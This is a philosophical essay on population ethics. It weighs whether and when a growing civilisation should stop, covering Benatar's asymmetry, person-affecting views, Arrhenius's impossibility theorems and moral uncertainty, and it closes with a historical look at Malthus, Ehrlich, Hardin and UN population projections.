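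Rejecting the second premise requires holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It measures each person's welfare with two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. In its simplest form, it uses the second number only to break ties in the first. If some people in generation 1 had the deep goods and nobody in generation 5 gained or lost any, no number of people like those in generation 5 could outweigh the deep goods of generation 1. Generation 5 would still make the history slightly worse, and growth should still stop before it. Mogensen thinks that whether the world is good at present may also depend on the second premise. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. If such lives are slightly bad, their numbers could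 outweigh human happiness only if the premise is true.

The two main premises are in tension. The first is that no amount of slight badness is as bad as agony, and the second is that enough slight badness outweighs any amount of happiness. Together they already imply that no amount of happiness can outweigh agony. The argument needs both premises, but someone who doubts that slight harms add up without limit has a reason to reject the second, and someone who thinks they do has a reason to reject the first.

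### Benatar on the harm of coming into existence

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms the person who is created. If a person exists, the pains in their life are bad and the pleasures are good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, with no disadvantage to offset it. On this argument, the amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference to whether coming into existence is a harm, so it is a harm even when the life is blissful except for a single moment of pain.

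Benatar regards this asymmetry between pleasure and pain as a basic moral truth. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, he also defends it as the best explanation of several common judgements. The first is that we have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones. The second is that it is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not to refrain from having one who would suffer. The third is that parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can feel regret for the sake of a child who was never born. The fourth is that we are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but don't mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited islands.

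The philosopher Rivka Weinberg explains the judgement about duties differently. She argues that only people who exist at some time have interests, so creating a miserable person sets back somebody's interests and failing to create a happy one does not. Benatar replies that this is selective, because fulfilling a supposed duty to create a happy person would advance the interests of someone who will exist. The reply is fair, but a similar complaint applies to Benatar. He calls the absence of pain good by reference to the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. Judged by those same interests, having the pleasures of life is better than not having them, which would be an advantage of existing.

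Other critics, including Draper (2023) in *Benatar and Beyond* and Mogensen (2021) in *Do not go gentle*, grant the asymmetry but deny that Benatar's conclusion follows. Mogensen imagines a woman, Davina, who could live for two periods. In one possible life, her welfare is 1 in each period and she never suffers. In another, it is 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. Benatar says explicitly that a life without suffering is neither a harm nor a benefit, so the first life is no worse for Davina than never existing. The second life seems better for her than the first, since a period of bliss more than makes up for a little pain. So if never existing were better than the second life, it would also be better than the first, which Benatar denies. He could reply that the bliss doesn't make up for the pain, but then it would be hard to see why anyone alive should ever accept a little pain for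 a much greater pleasure. Brown also uses Benatar's statement about painless lives to argue against him.

Benatar also argues that people greatly overrate their lives, because evolution has made them optimists. This argument doesn't depend on the asymmetry, so someone could accept it without believing that a pinprick can make a wonderful life a harm. If everyone in the closed world had overrated their life by 25 points, generation 3 would really be at −5, and even the total view would favour stopping after generation 2.

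Benatar would prefer that no generation exist, not even the first, unless its lives were entirely free of pain. Because he counts a life without any suffering as neutral, his asymmetry alone doesn't support the stronger antinatalism that Roberts describes, which opposes creating even perfectly happy people.

Benatar defends a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and the last of them die in the ordinary way, but not a "killing-extinction", in which living people are killed. A life that was not worth starting may still be well worth continuing, because a person who already exists has interests that death would frustrate. Since the last people might have miserable lives, with nobody to look after them, he also considers a phased extinction, in which each generation has fewer children than the one before. In the closed world, a generation of ten billion people might be followed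 by one of five billion and then one of 2.5 billion, instead of by nobody or by 20 billion.

### Why the unborn lose nothing

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If the members of generation 1 choose to have no children, and being the last generation doesn't make their lives worse, the choice is worse for nobody. The 20 billion people of generation 2 would have had good lives, but they never exist, so they lose nothing. This is an equivalence view, and it permits the civilisation to stop after any generation.

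Taken strictly, such a view can't even explain why generation 5 should not exist. If existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, then creating 160 billion bad lives is worse for nobody. Supporters usually add the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have a reason not to create a bad life but at most a weak reason to create a good one. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, calls a version of this the common-sense view. With the asymmetry, stopping after any of the first four generations is acceptable and continuing to generation 5 is not.

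The difference from the total view is larger when bad times come before good ones. On the total view, a generation 6 of 160 billion people at welfare 3 would add 480 billion points, enough to justify going through generation 5, which subtracts 160 billion. If good new lives count for only a tenth of their welfare, generation 6 adds only 48 billion points, too few to make up for that loss.

Person-affecting views also permit ending a civilisation early when this benefits people already alive. Suppose that each person in generation 3 could gain one point of welfare by using up what generation 4 would need. On the total view, this makes things much worse, because it gives up 400 billion points of welfare to gain 40 billion. On a person-affecting view, it is an improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses.

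Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, reaches a milder version of this conclusion without ignoring future people. He agrees that potential people cannot be harmed by not being born. But he thinks a history with less of what makes life valuable is worse, even if it is worse for no one in particular. A large enough gain to the living can offset this impersonal loss. If each member of generation 3 gained 15 points, the total gain would be 600 billion points, and the total view would also favour taking it. In such a case the early end is better because the last people gain from it, not because later lives would have been bad.

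Parfit's case of a woman who could wait and have a healthier child shows the main weakness of person-affecting views. Suppose a different policy could have given the closed world a fourth generation at 50 instead of 5, but with different people in it. On a strict person-affecting view, the happier generation would not count as better, because the people who live at 5 would never have existed under the other policy. This makes the view a doubtful guide to when a civilisation should end.

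### Whether the asymmetry makes extinction better

The procreation asymmetry may seem to favour an early end, not merely permit one. Among billions of future people, some will certainly be miserable. Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that, under the asymmetry, their misery counts against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". It would then always be better to let humanity die out.

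Mogensen replies that this inference assumes the decomposition principle, which says that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. He finds the same assumption in Benatar's argument. He thinks supporters of the asymmetry have good reason to reject it. Adding a good life can't be neutral in the sense of leaving a history exactly as good as before. If it were, adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would both be exactly as good as adding nobody, and so exactly as good as each other, although the person is better off at 6. Instead, the history with the added life must be incomparable to the one without it. If something bad is added too, the two histories can remain incomparable, so the result need not be worse, as with a range of critical levels. The following histories show how this happens on the asymmetry.

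| History | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No births | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

On the asymmetry, having no births is not better than adding two people with modest lives, since both lives are worth living. Adding one person with a bad life and one with a good life seems better than adding two with modest lives, because one person loses only 2 while the other gains 4. Anything better than that would also be better than adding two modest lives, so having no births is not better than adding a bad life along with a good one.

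In the closed world, the asymmetry implies, as a range of critical levels did, that stopping after generation 3 is not better than going on to the end. If all 240 billion people of generations 4 and 5 were at 0.5, every added life would be worth living, so stopping would not be better. The actual figures seem better still, because their total is twice as high. Stopping after generation 4 is still better than going on, because generation 5 adds only bad lives. Mogensen's argument counters the claim that a few miserable people are enough to make a largely happy future bad.

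Mogensen's argument succeeds against Holtug's, but its scope is limited. It assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's fall into a life not worth living. That is easy to accept when the fall is from 1 to −1. But if the second person were tortured so that others could be blissful, many supporters of the asymmetry would deny that the last history was better, and the argument would lack a premise it needs. Mogensen also considers the asymmetry only as a claim about value, while others hold it as a claim about what we owe to people. They can say that every miserable person could complain about being created, while nobody can complain about never being born. A case for extinction based on such complaints doesn't obviously depend on the decomposition principle.

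The argument also gives little support to those who want humanity to survive, because if neutral lives can cancel out bad things, they can cancel out good things too. Suppose that having a child would raise a parent's welfare from 5 to 6, and that the child's welfare would be 1. On the asymmetry, this need not be better than having no child, because a history with both people at 5 would be better than one with them at 6 and 1, yet no better than the parent living alone at 5. Mogensen concludes that even if we found other reasons to value humanity's survival, such as the continuation of its culture, the neutrality of the new lives might cancel them. On this version of the asymmetry, then, neither survival nor extinction need be better than the other.

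### Whether a later end catches more people

Another argument for ending early starts from the assumption that some catastrophe will eventually destroy the civilisation whatever anyone does. If each generation is twice as large as the one before, the last of five generations contains 16 of every 31 people who ever live, and each generation of delay doubles the number of victims. Benatar uses similar arithmetic when he describes parents as the tip of a "generational iceberg". If every couple has three children, an original pair has 88,572 descendants over ten generations, and two-thirds of them belong to the tenth.

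In the closed world as described so far, nobody suffers from belonging to the last generation. To test the argument, suppose that a catastrophe takes the same number of points from everyone in the last generation, whichever generation that is.

| Last generation | People the catastrophe hits (billions) | Share of all who ever live | Total if each loses 10 points (billions) | Total if each loses 30 points (billions) |
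|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 700 | 500 |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 40 | 57% | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 80 | 53% | 2,200 | 600 |
| 5 | 160 | 52% | 1,240 | −1,960 |

Negative utilitarians accept the argument. If the loss consists of suffering, each delay doubles it and adds the ordinary suffering of the extra generations. Benatar also accepts the argument, because he thinks the people struck by the catastrophe would have been better off never existing, even if it had not happened.

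The total view counts the whole of the extra people's lives, not only how they end. Delay also spares the previous generation, which would otherwise have been the last. Since each generation is twice the size of the one before, adding another is better whenever its welfare without the catastrophe would be more than half the loss. With a loss of 10 points, the new generation's welfare must be above 5. Generation 4's would be exactly 5, so stopping after generation 3 or generation 4 is equally good. With a loss of 30, the welfare must be above 15, so growth should stop after generation 3. A catastrophe can therefore make an earlier ending best on the total view, but only if it is severe compared with the lives that come before it.

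With a loss of 30 points per person, all 40 billion people in generation 3 have bad lives, at −10 each. The total view still favours creating them, because their lives subtract 400 billion points while the 20 billion people of generation 2 avoid a loss of 600 billion. Anyone who thinks we should not create miserable people to benefit happier ones will favour ending early in this case.

Person-affecting views reject the argument as long as the victims' lives remain worth living. Suppose the catastrophe takes 10 points from each victim and is delayed from generation 1 to generation 2. Each member of generation 1 gains 10 points. The members of generation 2 live at 40, and would otherwise never have existed. The delay doubles the number of victims but is worse for nobody. A delay from generation 3 to generation 4 is different, because the members of generation 4 would end up at −5. On the procreation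 asymmetry, those 80 billion bad lives count against the delay and would have to be weighed against the relief to generation 3.

On the average view, the catastrophe itself is a reason for delay, because a later catastrophe hits a smaller share of all the people who ever live. If each person it hits loses 10 points, the average falls by 10 points if it strikes generation 1 but only about 5 if it strikes generation 5. The average view still favours stopping after generation 1, because later lives are worse even without the catastrophe.

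The case for an early end also depends heavily on whether the catastrophe is unavoidable. Mogensen discusses a related argument that extinction at any given date is never a great loss, since whatever caused it would probably have struck soon afterwards. He compares extinction to the death of a young person who steps in front of a bus. We measure her loss by imagining that the bus never hit her, not that she survived the crash and died of her injuries a few weeks later. If a civilisation can prevent its catastrophe, we should likewise compare its extinction with a history in which the catastrophe never happens, and ending later need not expose anyone to it.

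Even if nothing can prevent the catastrophe, a later one has more victims only if the population is growing. If the population is constant, the number of victims is the same whenever the catastrophe happens, and if it is shrinking, the number falls over time. If ten billion people were followed by five billion and then by two and a half billion, a catastrophe in the third generation would hit a quarter as many people as one in the first.

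## What the impossibility theorems and moral uncertainty imply

Every view described so far has at least one implication that many people find unacceptable. Arrhenius's impossibility theorems explain why. Each shows that no ranking of populations can meet all of a particular set of plausible conditions.

### One theorem in full

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considers rankings that depend only on people's welfare. They must be transitive and complete, so that of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. He sets six conditions:

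- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. Without this, a ranking could favour making everyone worse off.
- Addition: if adding some people who are worse off than everyone already there makes things worse, then adding a greater number who are worse off still is at least as bad. If one extra person at 40 would be a change for the worse, five extra people at 30 should be no better.
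- Minimal non-extreme priority: there is some number, perhaps a million or a trillion, such that adding that many excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of people in all with lives barely worth living. Otherwise, avoiding one slightly bad life would matter more than any gain to any number of others.
- No Repugnant Conclusion: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
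- No Sadistic Conclusion: adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives.
- No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: a perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. The equal population has more welfare and shares it more evenly.

To see why no ranking can meet all six, suppose that one does. Suppose also that no population of barely good lives (levels 1 to 4) can beat an excellent population of ten billion people at level 80. Finally, let a million excellent lives make up for one slightly bad life. If the true numbers are larger, the same argument works with larger populations.

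| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 80 |
| B | A's members and 1,000,001 more at 4 |
| C | A's members and 1,000.001 billion more at 3 |
| D | 1,010.001 billion at 4 |
| E | A's members, 1 million more at 80 and one person at −1 |
| F | A's members, 1 million more at 80 and 1,000 billion at 1 |
| G | 1,010.001 billion at 2 |

The first half of the proof shows that B is at least as good as C. A is at least as good as D, because no population of barely good lives is better than A. D is at least as good as C, because D is perfectly equal and its average of 4 is higher than C's 3.76. So A is at least as good as C. If B were worse than C, it would also be worse than A, so adding about a million people at 4 would make A worse. By the addition condition, adding a trillion people at 3 would be at least as bad, so B would be at least as good as C, which contradicts the assumption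 that B is worse.

In the second half, E is at least as good as B by the priority condition, and therefore at least as good as C. C is better than G by dominance, since they are the same size and everyone in C is at 3 or above. So E is better than G. But G is at least as good as F, because G is equal and has a higher average, 2 compared with 1.78. And F is at least as good as E, because F adds a trillion good lives, whereas E adds one bad life. So G is at least as good as E, which contradicts E being better than G.

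No ranking of populations can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion while also satisfying the priority condition. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, a ranking must give vast numbers of barely good lives little or no value. It then can't rank adding those lives below adding one bad life without reaching the Sadistic Conclusion. But the priority condition allows one bad life to be added if a million excellent lives are added with it.

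### What each view gives up

| View | Condition it gives up | Growth in the closed world should stop after |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | No Repugnant Conclusion | Generation 4 |
| Average view | No Sadistic Conclusion | Generation 1 |
| Critical level of 10 | No Sadistic Conclusion | Generation 3 |
| Variable-value view, with g(N) = N/(N + 50) | No Sadistic Conclusion | Generation 2 |
| Sider's view | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | Generation 4 |
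| Maximin | Minimal non-extreme priority | Generation 1 |

In 1991 Theodore Sider described, without endorsing, a view that ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. If each weight is half the previous one, two people with welfare levels of 100 and 20 have a value of 100 + 10, or 110. Two people at 65 have a value of only 97.5, although their average is higher. The view treats bad lives the same way, starting from the worst. Adding one more hellish life together with one barely good life therefore counts as an improvement in a world already crowded with hellish lives.

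Maximin fails the priority condition because it ranks populations by their worst-off member, so one person at −1 outweighs any number of excellent lives. Sakamoto's first formula also fails it, since a single bad life can outweigh a history of excellent ones. But a view that treats only terrible suffering as beyond compensation can satisfy the condition, because the bad life in the condition is only slightly bad. Such a view must then give up one of the other five conditions.

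### Accepting a conclusion or changing the ranking

The simplest response is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Greaves points out that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives resolves the conflict in every existing impossibility theorem, and that the total view satisfies all the other conditions.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves a theorem that requires a ranking to avoid only the Very Repugnant Conclusion, not the Repugnant Conclusion. This includes cases where the lives are added to an existing population. The total view fails even this weaker requirement.

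The other conditions in this theorem are also modest. One is dominance, restricted to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal. Another is that a small loss to one of the best-off people can be justified if enough worse-off people gain. A third is that raising enough people from barely good to excellent lives can make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off that person is. The last is that, for some number of lives at some bad level, adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of the whole series and corrects an apparent problem in this theorem.

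The proof moves between welfare levels in small steps, and some philosophers deny that such steps always exist. Lexical total utilitarianism, for instance, implies that no series of slight losses leads from a life with deep goods to one with only trivial pleasures. This blocks the proof, but it is hard to believe. If each life in the series has one minute less of meaningful activity than the one before, it is not obvious which minute makes so great a difference.

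Another response is to give up completeness. With a critical range from 0 to 25, populations A and D are incomparable, so the first step of the earlier proof fails. Arrhenius replies that anyone who ranks populations by welfare alone needs a welfare-based reason for calling two of them incomparable. If we can compare the welfare of any two people, he finds it unclear why we could not compare a population of excellent lives with one of barely good lives. Broome's intuition that adding a person is often neutral could be such a reason.

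The 2011 theorem does not assume completeness, but some of its conditions require one option to be "at least as good" as another. A supporter of a critical range can reply that only the weaker claim that adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones is compelling.

Sakamoto's impossibility result also limits the relief that incompleteness offers, because it doesn't need completeness. If adding people with welfare just above zero is always at least as good as adding any number of people just below it, and value changes smoothly with welfare, then adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding a million. So if large enough gains to others could make up for adding one neutral life, the same gains would make up for adding a million, or any larger number. Sharing all the welfare equally would then give a vast population barely above zero, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Sakamoto's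 first formula avoids this conclusion only because, under it, such gains can't make up for even one neutral life.

Giving up transitivity, as Temkin and Rachels do, may not help. Arrhenius argues that he can restate the theorems in terms of what we ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. Instead of a circular ranking, we then get a moral dilemma in which every available action is forbidden. Greaves adds that the restated theorems also apply to moral theories that don't rank outcomes.

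Some theorists accept that which of two outcomes is better can depend on what other options are available. On one such view, people are harmed to the extent that they are worse off than they could have been, and the best outcome is the one with the least harm. If the only alternative to generation 4 is that nobody follows generation 3, creating it with a welfare of 5 harms nobody. Suppose a third option would give the same 80 billion people a welfare of 15. Creating them at 5 would then involve 800 billion points of harm and be worse than not creating them, although their lives would be the same as before. It's odd that an option nobody takes could count against their existence.

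### Questioning the conditions

A ranking might also depend on things other than welfare, such as liberty or whether people get what they deserve. Arrhenius replies that the contradiction returns if we apply the conditions only to populations that are equal in these respects. This reply works less well against the Saturation View. On that view, barely good lives can't be as varied as excellent ones, so some of the populations in the proof can't be equal in variety.

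Knutsson denies that the conditions are compelling. Four of Arrhenius's six main theorems assume that gains to people who already have good lives can make up for someone else's bad life. Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to pursue such gains, so he counts it in a view's favour that it rules them out. The other two theorems rely on comparisons between different levels of positive welfare, whose existence he denies. He also doesn't count it against a view that it implies having children is wrong.

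He also argues that examples of barely good lives tend to include illness, a bad start in life or exhausted natural resources. Readers may object to these ills rather than to low positive welfare itself. People who would rather not create generation 4 may be doing the same.

Knutsson is right that someone who rejects one of a theorem's premises need not accept its conclusion. But the priority condition is a very modest premise. To reject it, one must hold that raising a trillion people from 1 to 80 could not make up for one person living at −1 instead of 1. Most people will find that harder to believe than the condition. Knutsson can easily accept it because he doesn't believe there is any positive welfare to gain, so the dispute depends on whether there is.

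### What follows for an early end

The impossibility theorems show that our beliefs are inconsistent, so at least one of them is false, but they don't give us a good reason for giving up any particular one. If we had such a reason, a theory built on the remaining beliefs might still be justified, so Arrhenius goes too far when he writes that we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified.

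For the same reason, the impossibility theorems don't favour any particular stopping point. Someone who wants to end the closed world after generation 3 because the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion must explain why the Sadistic Conclusion is easier to accept. A totalist who rejects critical levels because of the Sadistic Conclusion must explain why the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to accept.

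The theorems do not support extinction as a default. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who accepted all six conditions could derive both that humanity should end at once and that it should never end. These derivations are only a reason to drop at least one of the conditions.

Views that disagree in theory can still agree about an actual choice. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, all axiologies agree on one policy, which would make the puzzles irrelevant in practice, though still a challenge in theory. In the closed world, all six views in the table above favour stopping before generation 5. They disagree about generations 2 to 4, where lives are good but getting worse.

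### Choosing without knowing which view is right

A civilisation would keep growing while it waited for philosophers to agree on population ethics. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord ask how someone should rank outcomes while unsure which view is correct. One answer is to follow the view in which they have the highest credence, or degree of belief. But if that credence is only 10%, they could end up choosing an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

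Greaves and Ord examine a different rule, maximising expected moral value. For each option, we multiply its value on each view by our credence in that view, and add the results. A view then has more influence on the decision if we have more credence in it, or if the options differ more in value on that view.

The rule requires a common scale. Suppose we must choose between four people at 50 and sixteen people at 25. The larger group is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so if we give the two views equal credence, the larger group seems better. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing how it ranks anything, and then the smaller group would seem better.

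One way to set the scale is to assume that some change matters equally on both views, such as giving everyone in generation 1 one more point of welfare. This adds 10 billion to the total and 1 to the average, so each point of average welfare counts as much as 10 billion points of total welfare. Adding generation 2 then gains 1,000 billion on the total view and loses 200 billion on the average view. If we divide our credence between these two views, adding generation 2 has positive expected moral value when our credence in the total view is above one-sixth.

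Now suppose generation 1 could be followed by 100,000 billion people at 5. Creating them would be a gain of 500,000 billion on the total view but a loss of only about 750 billion on the average view, because the average can't fall below 5. A credence of 0.15% in the total view would be enough to favour creating them.

Greaves and Ord show that, generally, any credence in the total view, however small, is enough to settle the choice if the population is large enough. This is because the importance of the choice grows without limit on the total view as the number of people at stake grows, but not on average, variable-value or person-affecting views.

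They also assess whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, and people alive now could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The total view would then favour the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view would oppose it. They put the ratio at 100 million for a plan to settle 100,000 planets.

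### Uncertainty about the critical level

Critical-level views, including the total view, all give a choice more weight as the population grows. Dividing our credence among several of them has the same result as accepting a single critical level equal to the average of theirs, weighted by our credences.

Take equal credence in the total view and a critical level of 10, and assume that a point of welfare counts the same on both. The expected moral value of a history is:

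V = ½(w₁ + … + wₙ) + ½[(w₁ − 10) + … + (wₙ − 10)] = (w₁ − 5) + … + (wₙ − 5)

This is a critical level of 5. In the closed world, the values after generations 1 to 5 are 750, 1,650, 2,250, 2,250 and 1,290 billion. Generation 4's welfare is exactly 5, so it adds nothing, and stopping after generation 3 is as good as stopping after generation 4. At 60% credence in the total view, the level is 4 and adding generation 4 improves the outcome; at 40%, the level is 6 and adding it makes the outcome worse.

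A view held with low credence can have as much influence as this one if its critical level is high. With 80% credence in the total view and 20% in a critical level of 25, the combined level is again 5. Adding generation 4 gains 400 billion on the first view and loses 1,600 billion on the second, and these cancel when weighted by credence. Greaves and Ord think that future lives would probably be above any plausible combined level, which would make large numbers a reason to avoid extinction. They accept that mediocre lives, or a high credence in demanding critical levels, could reverse this. Such a reversal is a serious possibility in a civilisation where life gets steadily worse.

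### Objections to maximising expected moral value

The result for generation 4 depends on the common scale. If everything mattered three times as much on the critical-level view, equal credence would give a combined level of 7.5, and generation 4 would make the history worse.

Other methods of setting the scale try to give each view equal influence. One makes the difference between the best and worst options the same on every view. With equal credence in the total and average views, this method favours stopping the closed world after generation 3, although that option is best on neither view. If we remove the option of continuing to generation 5, which is also best on neither view, the method favours stopping after generation 2. The scale based on generation 1 favours stopping after generation 4 in both cases. Greaves and Ord say it is unclear whether views on which value scales with the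 number of people would dominate in practice under methods like this one.

Another objection is that when the stakes are vast, a very unlikely view can determine the decision. For any population of excellent lives, some enormous population of lives just above the combined critical level ranks higher under the rule, even for someone who thinks all critical-level views are almost certainly false. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any benefit you name in return. If there is any chance he is telling the truth, a large enough promised benefit makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

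They agree that this may show the rule fails for tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. They reply that we still insure our homes against unlikely fires, and that nobody familiar with the debate should have a credence below about 1% in the total and critical-level views. This is a reasonable defence of using the rule in their more realistic cases. But it leaves open how small a credence must be before we may ignore it, which someone deciding about trillions of future lives would need to know.

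The rule can also favour an early end. Views that give extra weight to suffering seem to keep their influence as numbers grow, although Greaves and Ord doubt that any plausible view outside the critical-level family would. Suppose that we have 98% credence in the total view and 2% in a view that counts each unit of suffering ten times. If the members of generation 4 have 35 units of happiness and 30 of suffering each, adding them gains 400 billion on the first view and loses 21,200 billion on the second. The expected loss is 32 billion, and it would grow in proportion to the size of the generation.

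## Whether growth must lower the quality of life

In the closed world, we simply assume that each generation is twice as large as the last and has worse lives. Anyone who wanted to end an actual civilisation early on these grounds would have to show that its population will keep growing and that growth will make lives worse. People have predicted both for more than two centuries, so we can compare many of their predictions with what happened.

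### Malthus's mechanism

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food output grows by at most a constant amount in the same time. If both start at one unit and food grows by one unit every 25 years, after a century there would be 16 units of people and 5 of food, leaving each person less than a third of the original ration. After two centuries there would be 256 units of people and 9 of food, and the ration would be under 4% of the original.

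Nobody can live on that, so something must stop the growth earlier. When people have more than they need to survive, they marry younger and more of their children live, so the population grows. The extra people have to farm worse soil or crowd onto the good soil, where each additional worker adds less food than the one before. Food per head falls until births no longer exceed deaths. Either hunger and disease kill more people, which Malthus called positive checks, or people marry later and have fewer children, which he called preventive checks. The population then stays at a standard of living that economists call subsistence. A new crop or a better plough makes people better off for a while, but the population grows again until living standards fall back to subsistence.

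Malthus's population stops growing at subsistence, but the population of the closed world keeps doubling until life is worse than neutral. If subsistence meant a lifetime welfare of 5, a Malthusian civilisation would settle there, and the total view would give no reason to end it. The mechanism leads to bad lives only if people whose lives are below neutral still have enough surviving children to replace themselves, which is possible because miserable people can still have children.

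The argument works only if higher incomes lead to more people, more people lower output per head, and technology improves too slowly to make up the difference. In the closed world, if a generation takes 25 years, output from the fixed resources would have to grow by 2.8% a year to keep up with a population that doubles each generation.

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Devereaux (2025) grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, but argues that the premises have seldom held for long. Population growth did sometimes push wages down, as in Europe before the Black Death, and wages often rose afterwards. But farming populations grew so slowly that an invasion, a plague or a new technique tended to arrive before they reached the ceiling. Even at the ceiling, people could live better than their ancestors on the same food. Devereaux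 compares eating 3,000 calories a day in a plaster house with clean water from an aqueduct to eating the same amount in a mud hut.

Malthus also wrote as Britain was entering the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow decades later. The population grows quickly in between, and Malthus mistook this temporary growth for a general law.

### Ehrlich's forecasts

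The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that, whatever anyone did, hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s and the world death rate would rise substantially. Famines killed millions of people in those decades, but not hundreds of millions, and the world death rate fell.

Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, thinks such a disaster might have happened if farmers had gone on producing food as before. Instead, the green revolution brought irrigation, fertilisers, pesticides and high-yield cereals, and wheat harvests per hectare rose dramatically. Population growth also slowed, from about 2% a year in the 1960s to 1.2% by 2015. Greaves calculates that at the 1960s rate, the world's population would have reached 48 billion in 2100 and 350 billion in 2200.

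Like Ehrlich, *The Limits to Growth* mistook the limits of existing methods for the limits of the planet. This 1972 report for the Club of Rome assumed that food output per hectare could never exceed four times the average of the time. Julian Simon, an economist who disputed such limits, later reported a commercial farm that produced at least 125 times as much per hectare as this supposed maximum. The farm shows that the maximum was wrong, though not that the whole world could farm as intensively.

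These failures show how hard it is to say where the limit lies, though they don't prove that growth can never outrun the food supply. Greaves cites Joel Cohen's 1995 survey of 65 estimates of how many people the Earth can support. Half were between 5 and 14 billion, and a third were above 20 billion.

### Hardin's lifeboat

In his 1974 article "Lifeboat Ethics", the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that rich countries should not send food to poor ones, even if people starve as a result. He compared a rich country to a lifeboat that holds 50 people and has room for 60, with 100 more swimming around it. He concluded that the boat should take nobody, because taking everyone would sink it, and taking ten would use up its safety margin and require someone to choose which ten.

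The image rests on Hardin's belief that a famine cuts a country's population back to a number its land can feed. If food aid prevents this, he thought, the population keeps growing and the next crisis is larger, so saving lives now leads to more deaths later.

Whether this is true depends on how many children the survivors have. Suppose aid saves ten million people. If each generation is twice as large as the last, they will have 40 million grandchildren, and a later famine could kill more people than the first would have. If each couple instead has two surviving children, they will have ten million grandchildren. Hardin assumed rapid growth. He compared the United States, whose population he expected to double in 87 years, with a group of poorer countries whose population was doubling every 21 years. The group included Colombia and Thailand, where women now have fewer than two children on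 average. Birth rates fell as more children survived, more girls went to school and more women could get contraception. Aid can help with all of these, so withholding it could have delayed the fall in birth rates that Hardin thought necessary.

*Hardin's Lifeboat Adrift*, a hostile reply from Science for the People, calls Hardin's ecological analysis scientifically wrong, and the record on birth rates supports the criticism. Mandle (2004), in *Lifeboat Ethics*, points to an inconsistency in Hardin, who insists that blame is irrelevant but argues a sentence later that a world food bank would leave "slovenly rulers" with no motive to save. If bad rulers are part of the reason people go hungry, population size is not the whole explanation.

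The lifeboat analogy also leaves out how unequally people consume. Ord distinguishes a soft limit, which people can exceed safely only by changing how they live, from a hard limit, which they can't exceed without disaster even with every available technology and policy. He adds that new technology or social change may raise even hard limits. Producing meat uses much more land than producing the same amount of food from crops, so the world could feed more people if they ate less meat. If rich people refuse and buy up scarce grain for their animals, poor people may starve even when the population is well below the hard limit. Ord remarks that if this counts as overpopulation, even two people are too many when the stronger takes everything.

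Hardin's reasoning is harder to answer when capacity really is fixed and admitting more people would kill everyone, as in Tännsjö's case of the last habitable country. But that case is about keeping some people alive, so it doesn't support ending a civilisation.

### The projected peak and the decline after it

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The division puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries, the average is below the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant without migration.

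Much of the remaining growth comes from past births. The world has so many young people that its population would keep rising for decades even if each couple had only enough children to replace themselves. The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the increase up to 2054 to this effect. The population would grow by about a quarter from 2024 to the peak, whereas in the closed world the last generation is sixteen times as large as the first.

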